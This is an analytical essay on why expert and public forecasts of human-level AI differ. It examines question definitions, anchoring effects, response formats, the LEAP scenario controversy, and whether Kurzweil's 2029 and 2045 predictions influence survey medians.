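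Surveys that define a milestone in nearly the same way can still produce different medians. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes 421 forecasters who also gave their views on HLMI, defined almost as it was in ESPAI. Half expected it by 2030, 17 years earlier than the ESPAI 2023 median, and 90 percent expected it by 2040. Most of them came through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, a website about AI progress, so they were probably unusually interested in rapid progress. They also answered later than the ESPAI 2023 respondents. Either difference could help explain the earlier median.

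### Asking how far a field has come

ESPAI also has an indirect question, which asks about past progress and leaves the forecasting to the analysts. The economist Robin Hanson had asked a similar question in an informal poll that he described in 2012. He asked a small number of AI researchers how far their subfield had come towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. A typical answer was 5 to 10 percent of the way. At that pace, reaching human-level ability would take 200 to 400 years in total.

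ESPAI asks respondents which area of AI they have worked in longest, how long they have worked in it, and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the area has covered in that time. Analysts then divide the time by the fraction to estimate how long the whole distance takes. If someone has worked on speech recognition for five years and thinks the field has covered a quarter of the distance, the estimate is 5 / 0.25 = 20 years.

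In 2023, the median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. The remaining wait may be even shorter, because the formula, as Grace and colleagues print it, counts from when the respondent started in the area, typically five years earlier. The formula also assumes a constant pace, but 60 percent of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, and only 17 percent said it had been faster in the first half.

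This result somewhat supports the HLMI date, but it can't show which date is better. The median projection is the date by which about half of respondents' areas would reach human level, while HLMI requires machines to do everything. Some areas are methods, such as reinforcement learning, and AI might be able to do every task without most methods ever reaching that level. Grace and colleagues argue only that it would be surprising if most researchers expected their own field to reach human level much earlier or much later than AI as a whole.

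The contrast with Hanson's result shows how sensitive such extrapolations are to who answers and when. His researchers estimated progress at 0.25 to 0.5 percent of the distance to human level a year, while a total of 19 years implies about 5 percent a year. Hanson asked about two decades that ended before deep learning dominated the field. The typical ESPAI respondent in 2023 was looking back on five years of rapid progress. Neither group could measure that distance, so the fractions are guesses. For someone who has worked in the field for 20 years, answering 5 percent instead of 10 adds two centuries to the projection.

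### What LEAP asks about AGI

LEAP's AGI question is much more detailed than ESPAI's, and some of its conditions should make the milestone easier to reach than FAOL. It leaves out physical work, allows machines to miss up to 10 percent of the useful tasks in each occupation, and lets them cost up to five times as much as human labor. It also fixes the human standard at 2025 performance, so the target doesn't rise if professionals become more productive. But machines have to beat a professional at the 90th percentile, and the system must be commercially available, whereas ESPAI's question requires only feasibility.

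The median expert's date of 2050, conditional on AGI before 2100, is far closer to the HLMI date than to the FAOL date, even though the question is about occupations. This is only weak evidence that the word "occupation" doesn't always produce very late dates, because LEAP's respondents answered in 2026, after more than two further years of AI progress, and the milestone is easier in several respects. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. They gave the same 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100 and a slightly earlier conditional median, 2047.

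Because the question asks when most panelists will *agree* that AGI exists, a panelist who expects her colleagues to be slow to recognize it should give a later date than her own forecast for AGI. Questions about what panelists will think are easy to misreport, as happened with the panel's scenario question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. That question asked what share of panelists would choose each scenario, not how likely each scenario was.

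A footnote in the institute's 2026 post gives a second, looser definition of AGI as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Top human performance is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, but "the vast majority" of tasks overall is easier to reach than 90 percent of tasks in every occupation, because a system could fail in one profession and still meet the footnote's definition. The 2050 median is for the longer definition in the main text.

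The post's title says that experts and superforecasters "update their AI timelines", but the post doesn't report a change in their AGI dates. The question the institute repeated from 2025 was about AI's impact on society by 2040. Panelists rated this impact on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Someone could expect AI to matter more by 2040 without changing her date for AGI, so these figures don't show whether the panel's AGI timelines became shorter.

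The same wave shows how much the milestone matters when the panel stays the same. Its experts forecast when an AI model would complete software tasks that take human experts at least eight hours, with 80 percent success, on a benchmark run by the evaluation organization METR. The median expert's 50 percent year was 2030, twenty years before the conditional date for AGI. The gap reflects different milestones rather than a framing effect, but a headline that called both "human-level AI" would make it look like a huge disagreement.

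### Metaculus's two lists of tests

Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts from its users, has two long-running questions about general AI. Each replaces a broad definition with a list of tests that a single system has to pass:

| | Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot competition | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
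| Knowledge and reasoning | 90 percent on a test of working out what pronouns refer to, and a 75th-percentile score on SAT mathematics | At least 75 percent in every subject of a broad knowledge test, and 90 percent on average |
| Other skills | Exploring all the rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Solving interview-level programming problems and assembling a complex model car |

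The stronger list includes robotics, which LEAP's definition leaves out, but neither list requires a machine to do anyone's job. It is natural to expect the weaker milestone first, but that order isn't logically necessary, since a system could assemble the car and still fail at *Montezuma's Revenge*.

Lists like these make it much easier to tell whether the milestone has arrived, but the date depends on whichever test a system passes last. A system that does well on everything else could fail to qualify because nobody has trained it on an old video game. Forecasters who expect this should give a later date, even if they think AI will be very capable long before then.

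Grace and colleagues report that the median for the stronger question was 2039 in 2023 and had fallen to 2031 by early 2025. They compare it with several other judgment-based forecasts, whose medians ranged from 2040 to 2060. The HLMI date of 2047 falls within that range, while the FAOL date of 2116 is 56 years past the end of it. Most of those forecasts were about general or "transformative" AI, not the automation of every occupation, so the comparison can't show that the FAOL date is wrong.

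## Example numbers and answer options supplied with the question

Besides defining the milestone, a survey question often supplies other material, such as a current figure, a list of comparable events or a set of scenarios to choose from. This material can make the question easier to understand, but it can also change the answers, for example through anchoring, which psychologists have studied for half a century. ESPAI's fixed-years questions also supply numbers, but anchoring on those years can't explain why the FAOL forecasts moved later.

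### A wheel, a house price and a pair of dice

In their 1974 article, Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment with a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 and rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants watched it spin, judged whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number it stopped at, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent after a 10 and 45 percent after a 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

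The anchoring index, the usual measure of such an effect, divides the difference between the two estimates by the difference between the two anchors. Here it is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 36 percent. The index would be 0 percent if people ignored the anchor and 100 percent if they repeated it.

The Many Labs project, which Klein and colleagues published in 2014, asked more than 6,000 people in 36 samples four anchoring questions from a 1995 study by Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman. Participants saw a number that was clearly too low or too high, then estimated a quantity such as the height of Mount Everest. On every question, the estimates of the low-number and high-number groups differed by more than one standard deviation, a larger effect than in the original study.

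Merely having a number in view seems to affect people's estimates much less. In 2008, Clayton Critcher and Thomas Gilovich reported that background numbers, such as the one in a product's name, moved estimates. David Shanks and colleagues found little sign of this when they repeated some of the work in 2020.

Anchoring also affects professionals. In a 1987 study, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had real estate agents and business students inspect a house in Tucson, Arizona, and estimate its value. Everyone received the same information except the listing price, which ranged from 12 percent below an independent appraisal to 12 percent above it. The agents' average estimate was $67,811 with the lowest listing price ($65,900) and $75,190 with the highest ($83,900). The anchoring index was 41 percent for the agents and 48 percent for the students. Few agents named the listing price among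 their main considerations.

The first experiment included only about twenty agents, so the 41 percent is imprecise. Agents can also learn something about a house from its listing price, so it is reasonable for them to rely on it to some extent. In 2006, Birte Englich, Mussweiler and Strack tested numbers that were irrelevant to the judgment by having German legal professionals roll loaded dice before sentencing a hypothetical shoplifter. Those who rolled a total of 9 chose about eight months on average, and those who rolled a 3 chose about five.

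Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start at the anchor, move towards a plausible value and stop too soon. Someone who finds anything from 20 to 45 percent plausible would stop near 45 if she started at 65, and near 20 if she started at 10. Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed in 1997 that people selectively recall evidence that fits the anchor. To judge whether the African share is above or below 65 percent, a person considers whether it could be 65 and thinks of all the African countries she knows. Those countries are still on her mind when she makes her own estimate.

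The two accounts suggest different remedies. Trying harder should reduce insufficient adjustment, but paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect in the wheel experiment, which is some evidence against that account. Selective recall should shrink if people look for evidence against the supplied number, much as the SRI interviewers asked experts to explain an extreme outcome. Survey respondents may also take a number as a hint, since they can reasonably assume that the designers chose it for a reason.

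### Extinction risk as a percentage and as odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect in a survey about human extinction. Alongside a 2022 forecasting tournament for experts and superforecasters, it polled 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and US according to Bridget Williams. When asked for a percentage, the graduates gave median estimates of 5 percent for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI.

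In a follow-up survey, graduates from the same sample instead filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance. They also saw ten example probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, for extinction from any cause, and by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million, for extinction caused by AI.

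The follow-up changed both the response scale and the examples. A percentage box suggests a whole number from 0 to 100, and the smallest above zero is 1 in 100. The X in "1 in X" has no upper limit, and people mostly see odds written this way when they read about rare events such as winning a lottery. The examples alone could also have lowered the answers. Someone who decides that extinction is less likely than a given baby becoming president has to write a number above 10 million, as the median respondent did.

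Separating the effect of the scale from that of the examples would take four randomly assigned groups, two answering in percentages and two in odds, with one of each pair shown the examples. A fifth group could see only common events, such as rolling a five with a die (1 in 6). Without these comparisons, the whole effect could come from the scale, the examples or their combination.

ESPAI's respondents also gave a median of 5 percent for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and AI Impacts argues in its survey FAQ that they are unlikely to have meant something far smaller. A researcher whose real guess was 0.0001 percent would round it to 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10 percent or more, and it would be strange if they too meant tiny numbers. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher answers. The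 FAQ's author, who leads the survey, also knows of only one observation of the odds effect.

The point about rounding is sound but not conclusive, because the graduates' median for extinction was also 5 percent and still fell sharply in the follow-up. They may never have had a definite number in mind to round. The same may be true of many AI researchers, since even those who had discussed the subject at most a few times gave a median of 5 percent.

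Experts who have considered views, or who work with probabilities every day, should be less affected by the format than the graduates, but how much less is unknown. The effect on the graduates was so large that even if it were a thousand times smaller among experts, changing the format would still lower an estimate of 5 percent to about 1 in 15,000.

AI Impacts does have evidence that the 5 percent median stays the same under some other changes of wording. Each respondent to the 2023 ESPAI received one of three extinction questions. The median was 5 percent for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances at any time, 5 percent for the same outcome within 100 years, and 10 percent for the same outcome caused by humans losing control of AI. The higher median for the last question is logically odd, because losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction.

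Rounding probably explains much of that difference. Grace and colleagues report that 47 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance on the general question and 51 percent did so on the loss-of-control question. Because respondents favor round numbers, this four-point shift was enough to double the median. All three versions asked for a plain probability, so we can't tell from them whether asking for odds would change the answers.

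The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 0.08 percent chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 if AI progresses slowly. At least half of those experts evidently didn't treat 1 percent as the lowest possible answer. This makes it less likely that everyone feels limited to whole percentages, but it doesn't show which answer format best reflects what people believe.

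People tend to treat very unlikely events as impossible until someone asks about them, and then to overrate them. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023), a post co-written with the institute, describes plans to check whether skilled forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities, and how accurate they are in simulated worlds where researchers know the true odds. The institute also considered asking whether a risk is higher or lower than that of a lightning strike. This comparison might help people with unfamiliar numbers, but the same procedure produced anchoring in the wheel experiment.

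The lesson for AI dates is more limited. Writing "1 in 2" instead of "50 percent" makes little difference, so the headline year should hardly move. The early part of the curve could shift more. In ESPAI's fixed-years half, for example, the 6 percent average chance of FAOL within ten years came entirely from people who didn't answer 0. If odds and rare examples led those people to answer 1 in several thousand, the aggregate forecast would reach 10 percent later. Examples for a date question would more naturally be past technologies and the time each took to arrive, which the graduates' survey didn't test.

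### The slow, moderate and rapid scenarios

Answer options can influence people even without an example answer. In 1985, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked German adults how much television they watched each day. When the options ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", 16 percent chose the top option. When the lowest option was "up to two and a half hours", 38 percent reported watching more than that. People seem to take the middle of a scale as typical and place themselves in relation to it.

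LEAP's first survey raised a similar concern. It described three scenarios for AI capabilities at the end of 2030, labeled slow, moderate and rapid. In a November 2025 forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard criticized the question, mainly because even the slow scenario described large advances. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It can write songs that listeners rate as highly as a major label's releases, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. AI has to do these things about as reliably as a professional and at no greater cost.

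Panelists had no option for less progress than the slow scenario. Bouchard argued that this scenario therefore set a high minimum and could anchor people's expectations, and pointed out that Metaculus users didn't expect household robots until mid-2032. That comparison is loose because the Metaculus question is about a reliable, general robot, while the scenario allows slow ones that need some human help.

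One of the report's authors, replying in a personal capacity, answered that the question asks for the *best-matching* scenario, so a panelist who expects stagnation can choose "slow". Adding scenarios would have lengthened an already long question, and other questions in the survey cover a wider range of outcomes. Some people had complained of the opposite, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. The author accepted that framing could matter and said that LEAP would include tests of it.

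The best-match rule lets a pessimist answer, but it doesn't rule out anchoring. A person who reads that "slow" progress means robots loading dishwashers may take that as the cautious view and raise her own expectations. To test for this, the institute could give a random half of the panel a fourth scenario in which AI hardly improves. If only the share choosing "slow" fell, the original scenarios probably did little harm. If the share choosing "rapid" fell too, the options were affecting what people expected, or at least how they divided up their answers.

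The average answer for the slow scenario was 28 percent. Under the rule, this figure covers everything from no progress at all to the advances in the scenario, so it can't show how likely the panel thought a plateau near current levels was. The first version of the report by Murphy and colleagues nevertheless described it as the chance of such a plateau.

Bouchard also noticed that the scenario question had been misreported. It asked what share of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. As an example of the difference, Bouchard imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. Almost all of them will agree on whether it has, so someone who thinks an eruption is 51 percent likely might answer 100 percent, and someone who thinks it is 49 percent likely might answer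 0.

The report's author defended the wording by arguing that no outside fact will settle which scenario fits best. The panel's later judgment gives the institute something to score forecasts against, so it can reward accuracy. The institute scores these answers by squared error, so the best answer is the average of the possible shares, weighted by their probabilities. For the volcano, someone who sees a 51 percent chance of an eruption should answer 0.51 × 100 + 0.49 × 0 = 51 percent, the same as her probability.

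This works only if the future panel will be unanimous. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a probability *p*, expects a share *a* of her colleagues to choose "rapid" if it happens, and expects a share *b* to choose it anyway if it doesn't. Her best answer is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23 percent, and very different beliefs lead to that number:

| Chance of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Best answer |
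|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Any | 23% | 23% |
| 10% | 50% | 20% | 23% |
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

The future panelists will probably disagree, since people already disagreed in 2025 about whether the slow scenario had arrived. Some panelists may also have given their own probability of rapid progress instead of the forecast the question asked for. The institute's researchers treated the two as interchangeable in their report, so at least one panelist probably did too.

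By early December 2025, the institute had corrected the report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. This describes the question accurately, but readers still can't tell which question each panelist had in mind. In a blog post that month, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still gave the figure as a 23 percent chance. Asking panelists separately for their own probability and for the share of panelists they expected to choose the scenario would have avoided the confusion and still given the institute a forecast to score.

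### A baseline that later changed

The historical data that LEAP gives its panelists can both inform their forecasts and anchor them. For the question about work hours, LEAP told panelists that generative AI assisted 2 percent of US work hours, a figure from an early version of an economics paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6 to 6.6 percent, and Murphy and colleagues used the midpoint, 4.1 percent, as their baseline.

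The median expert's forecast for 2030 was 18 percent. The report describes this as roughly four times the current level of 4.1 percent, but panelists had seen a lower baseline, and 18 percent was nine times that figure. If they forecast by multiplying the baseline, the same ninefold growth from 4.1 percent would have given about 37 percent. If they instead estimated how many jobs AI could plausibly help with, the baseline may have mattered little. Showing each figure to a random half of the panel would have distinguished between these possibilities.

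### An added example that made no difference

ESPAI 2023 included a small experiment on supplied examples. Respondents said how much society should prioritize AI safety research compared with now, and the question included examples to explain the term. Half saw the four examples from earlier editions, and the other half also saw a fifth, about biases in AI. Grace and colleagues found that the addition did not affect the results, so they combined the two groups.

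About 1,330 people answered, and 70 percent of them wanted a higher priority. With about 665 people in each half, chance could produce a difference of around five percentage points in either direction, so the test could have missed a small effect, but it makes a large one unlikely.

This result is compatible with the sharp fall in the extinction forecasts because the supplied material was so different. The fifth example contained no number, and respondents chose from five verbal options, from "much less" to "much more". They had also already read four examples, so one more could add little to their idea of safety research. The graduates, by contrast, had to give a number on an open-ended scale, with other numbers on that scale in front of them, for an event they had probably never tried to quantify. This is consistent with Jacowitz and Kahneman's finding that anchors tended to have more influence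 when people felt less sure of their answers.

A fixed-probabilities question about HLMI shares several of these features, since the milestone is unfamiliar, the answer is a number of years, and the scale has no upper end. The riskiest addition would be a sample answer showing respondents how to fill in the form, such as "10 percent by 2030, 50 percent by 2040". A survey could measure the effect by randomly splitting respondents into two halves and showing one a sample answer with a 50 percent year of 2040 and the other a sample answer with 2080. If the anchoring index were 36 percent, as in the wheel experiment, the two group medians would be about 14 years apart, slightly more than the change in ESPAI's HLMI date between 2022 and 2023.

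## Whether Kurzweil's and other public predictions influence respondents

Even when a survey form includes no sample dates, respondents may already have dates in mind from public predictions. The best-known are from Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author who has worked on AI for more than sixty years. He expects AI to reach human level by 2029 and a "singularity" around 2045. Several survey medians lie between 2040 and 2050, which raises the possibility that some respondents are repeating his forecasts.

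### Two dates for two events

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the terms of his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes their version of the test by the end of 2029. Three judges each interview the computer and three people by text message for two hours apiece, a total of 24 hours. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

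The singularity is a later event, in which people merge with AI and multiply their intelligence. Kurzweil dated it to about 2045 in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, and AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his argument. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ computations per second in the early 2030s. If the world spends $10¹² a year on computing, it will then add 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ computations per second each year, which is his estimate for all human brains combined. He expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ by the mid-2040s, so each year's new hardware would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

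AI Impacts objects that it is unclear why the singularity should wait for a factor of a billion, when the early 2030s would already be disruptive. Kurzweil's prediction also depends on software keeping up with hardware. He expects the software to come from rapid progress in understanding the brain, and other commentators disagree with him mainly on this point.

Kurzweil's dates have hardly changed since. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he still predicts the singularity around 2045 and writes that "we have kept on schedule" for it. The book's jacket repeats 2029 for human-level AI, and Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil’s predictions* quotes him calling 2029 "the consistent date I've predicted".

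Only Kurzweil's 2029 date concerns the kind of milestone that surveys ask about. The closest match is AGI-09's question about the Turing test. According to AI Impacts, some respondents asked which version of the test to consider, and the organizers told them to think of a one-hour conversation rather than a five-minute one. A straight line between the group medians for a 10 percent chance (2020) and the best guess (2040) gives about 28 percent by 2029, so the typical respondent probably expected Kurzweil to lose his bet. Survey medians also resemble his 2045 date, but that prediction concerns a different event. A respondent could still anchor on the year, since even dice rolls produced anchoring in the laboratory.

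The idea that forecasters influence each other came up in an online discussion of *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), which analyzed 95 published forecasts of human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong wrote that forecasters rarely cite one another. Kurzweil was an exception, but people mostly quoted his estimates to say that he was wrong. A commenter replied that people absorb forecasts from background reading without citing them, and suggested waiting until the 2020s and 2030s to see whether expert predictions still clustered around 2040.

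Researchers do come across Kurzweil's 2029 prediction. For example, the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions it before any survey in its section on when AGI will arrive. But researchers may read a forecast without being influenced by it.

### Four explanations for a match

A survey median could come close to a public date for at least four reasons, and they have different implications:

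| Explanation | How it works | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | The date comes to mind and pulls the answer towards it | Even people who reject the forecaster's argument move towards the date |
| Deference | Respondents find the forecaster's argument or record convincing | People who trust the forecaster move, and move back if the argument fails |
| Selection | People who already agree are more likely to join the groups surveyed | Groups differ, but reminding people of the date changes nothing |
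| Shared evidence | Respondents and forecaster extrapolate from the same trends | People who have never heard of the forecaster give similar dates |

A researcher who knows both the strengths and weaknesses of Kurzweil's record can reasonably give his date some weight. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) report that volunteers checked the forecasts in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and found them surprisingly accurate. However, Kurzweil's assessment of his own record was very inaccurate, and they count this against his later predictions.

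If many respondents rely on the same public prediction, a survey counts one person's argument many times. When the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of ρ, the average of n answers is only as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. For Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents, a correlation of 0.05 would make the average only as precise as that of 18 independent answers. Sandberg and Bostrom had a similar worry about their 2011 poll because the conference included visiting groups whose members presumably held correlated views.

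Shared evidence explains some of the agreement. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* includes several forecasts that extrapolate from hardware, as Kurzweil's does. In 1988, Waltz predicted human-level hardware by 2017 and thought human-level AI might take another twenty years, until about 2037. In 1993, Eder argued for 2035. Neither could have taken the date from Kurzweil's books of 1999 and 2005, in which he first predicted human-level AI by 2029. In 2015, Sutton gave a 50 percent chance by 2040, also based largely on hardware trends.

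But not everyone who looks at hardware trends arrives at the 2030s. In 1978, Hans Moravec thought that machines able to think as well as a human might begin to appear ten years later, if software kept pace. In 1993, Vernor Vinge argued for less than thirty years. The predicted date depends on how much computing power is equivalent to a brain and how far software lags behind hardware, and people who are unsure about both could easily rely on somebody else's estimate.

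### Do the medians stay put?

The commenter's test can distinguish people who anchor on a calendar date, whose expected wait gets a year shorter every year, from people who always say "about 25 years away," whose predicted date moves a year later every year. Müller and Bostrom warn of the second pattern in their introduction, where they write that AI predictions tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so" no matter when one asks.

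Two other surveys fall in the relevant period. AI Impacts lists a 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher with 164 respondents from three AI conferences. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of 296 machine learning researchers that closely followed ESPAI's questions.

| Survey | Year asked | 50 percent year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09, Turing test | 2009 | 2040 | 31 |
| Oxford poll | 2011 | 2050 | 39 |
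| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 2040 | 28 |
| ESPAI | 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| Gruetzemacher | 2018 | 2074 | 56 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
| ESPAI | 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| ESPAI | 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

The surveys show neither a consistent forecast date nor a consistent wait. Their median dates span 34 years, and the waits from survey to median date span 32. Much of that variation comes from changes in who answered and which milestone they forecast. Even the 2009 and 2011 groups, which Müller and Bostrom say overlapped significantly, gave medians ten years apart.

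The two earlier ESPAI rounds and the 2019 survey are the fairest to compare because they asked similar people similar questions. They gave dates of 2061, 2060 and 2060. If respondents had kept the wait constant at 45 years, the 2022 date would have been 2067. The nearly constant dates are evidence against the 25-year habit and fit a fixed calendar date very well.

The fixed date isn't Kurzweil's, though, and something other than anchoring could explain why it stays fixed. People with settled views and no surprising news should also keep giving roughly the same year. Their date should drift only a little later, because each year without HLMI rules out some early possibilities. For example, if someone in 2016 gave HLMI a 5 percent chance of arriving by 2022, her median in 2022 should be the year by which she had originally given it a 52.5 percent chance. If her original probabilities rose by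 about one percentage point a year, her median would become two or three years later.

The only evidence here that follows the same people over time comes from the 49 respondents to the 2019 survey who had answered the same form of the question in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that their forecasts had moved to later dates. The shift could come from the constant-distance habit, the drift just described or a real change of mind, and 49 people are too few to say much about the field.

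Between 2022 and 2023, the ESPAI date moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. Neither habit can produce such a jump, and Kurzweil's dates hadn't changed. Something else must have moved respondents, most likely the AI progress they had just seen. An anchor could still have affected the answers in both years. Suppose each answer was a weighted average of Kurzweil's 2045 and the respondent's own view, with 36 percent of the weight on Kurzweil's date, as in the wheel experiment. Respondents' own views would then have moved from about 2068 to 2048. The anchor would have reduced a 20-year shift to 13 years, and this couldn't be detected from the published medians alone.

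Rounding makes the medians even harder to interpret. Many respondents round to the decade, so if their views were spread evenly through the 2040s, their answers would cluster at 2040 and 2050, on either side of Kurzweil's 2045, even if none of them had heard of him. ESPAI's fixed-probabilities form asks for a number of years instead of a calendar year. Its 2023 median of 20 years for HLMI corresponds to 2043, but respondents may have chosen 20 because it is a round number.

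Answers of 2029 or 2045, the years in Kurzweil's predictions, would be better evidence of his influence than more common answers. Rounding to a decade can't produce 2029, and a habit of choosing round numbers should make 2045 about as popular as 2035 or 2055, other things being equal. Müller and Bostrom put their respondents' anonymous answers online, so an analyst could count these years. An excess at 2029 or 2045 would suggest that people had copied Kurzweil, but the count would miss anyone whose answer he had shifted by only a few years.

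### General-AI researchers and the most-cited authors

If Kurzweil's readers are unusually likely to attend conferences on artificial general intelligence, the effect should show up as a difference between groups. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median was 2040 for the conference group and 2050 for highly cited AI authors. The conference group's median was closer to Kurzweil's date of 2029, as both selection and deference would predict. A general pull towards 2045 can't explain the difference, because that year is midway between the medians and a pull would bring them closer together.

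Their answers to other questions are more informative. On the question about promising research approaches, 46 percent of the conference group chose whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain's workings in software, but none of the highly cited authors did. The conference group's median probability that machines would greatly surpass humans within 30 years of HLMI was 90 percent, compared with 50 percent for the highly cited authors. The conference group evidently shared more of Kurzweil's general outlook, with its emphasis on the brain and on rapid progress after human level, and anchoring on a date wouldn't produce that similarity.

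However, Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave. If Kurzweil's account of brain research had also persuaded people of his timeline, those who chose brain emulation should have given earlier dates. The gap between the groups is also only ten years, the smallest possible difference between answers rounded to the decade, and only 29 highly cited authors answered.

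AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* finds a larger gap in published predictions, where the median general-AI researcher is about two decades more optimistic than other AI researchers. It argues that people who expect rapid progress are more likely to enter the field. It also acknowledges that general-AI researchers may know more about the subject, and the predicted dates alone can't rule that out.

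An informal online poll in 2007 shows how strongly recruitment can matter. Bruce Klein, who worked at an AI company, asked when AI would surpass human-level intelligence. Goertzel and colleagues report that he got 888 responses, far more than the other early polls. The median was between 2030 and 2050, but Sandberg and Bostrom describe the respondents as mostly AI optimists, a bias that more answers from the same circle wouldn't have corrected.

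### What published predictions show

Armstrong and Sotala's data go back much further than the surveys. Researchers at the Singularity Institute searched the literature from the 1950s onwards and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, using the 50 percent year where one was stated and the midpoint where the prediction was a range.

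Of 62 predictions labeled as coming from experts, 21 (34 percent) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33 predictions (39 percent). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. A common explanation is that this range is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but far enough away that nobody can prove the prediction wrong during the forecaster's career.

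Armstrong and Sotala call the expert result weak evidence, which seems right. Most predictions fell outside the range, and different people made them in different decades, so they don't show anyone postponing a date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the pattern "moving horizon" bias and also notes how limited the data are. The pattern fits the later surveys poorly, since only one of the eight waits in the table above, the 24 years from 2023, falls between 16 and 25 years.

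The same collection offers a rough check on Kurzweil's influence. If forecasters had been copying him or each other, their dates should have converged over time. Armstrong and colleagues found no sign of this, and the standard deviation was 26 years even after excluding dates beyond 2100. But the collection ends in 2012, only seven years after *The Singularity Is Near* was published.

Published predictions are also a skewed sample of opinion. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* points out that people who expect AI soon have more reason to write about it. For example, the collection recorded the bet with Kapor as a prediction by Kurzweil but recorded nothing for Kapor, who had said only that the test would not happen by 2029. AI Impacts estimates that public statements give dates less than a decade earlier than surveys do. If respondents do anchor on dates they have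 read, those dates will tend to be early.

### An error in the comparison of experts

Armstrong and Sotala claimed that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, which would suggest that AI researchers have no special knowledge of timelines. Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the comparison was based on a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

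The spreadsheet recorded how each person had reached their prediction, but not whether they were an expert. In it, 62 entries were labelled "expert authority", the same as the number of supposed experts in the paper. This label seems to cover experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Experts who did give reasons were placed among the "non-experts". Kurzweil, Moravec and at least three others were in both groups, because the collection included several predictions by each of them.

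Armstrong then compared the predictions again, using the forecasters' actual backgrounds:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| General-AI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look quite different, although Armstrong warns that the data are very sparse. General-AI researchers resemble futurists such as Kurzweil more than other AI researchers do. This again fits selection or deference, and is hard to reconcile with a public date influencing everyone equally. The 2014 paper by Armstrong and colleagues had repeated the original claim, so readers may still find it in both places.

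### The Maes-Garreau law

Forecasters might also choose dates that suit their own hopes. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* describes the idea that people predict exciting technologies for the end of their own lifetimes. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* named it after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. Maes had collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds to computers. The dates reportedly matched the years in which the forecasters would turn seventy, but nobody kept the data.

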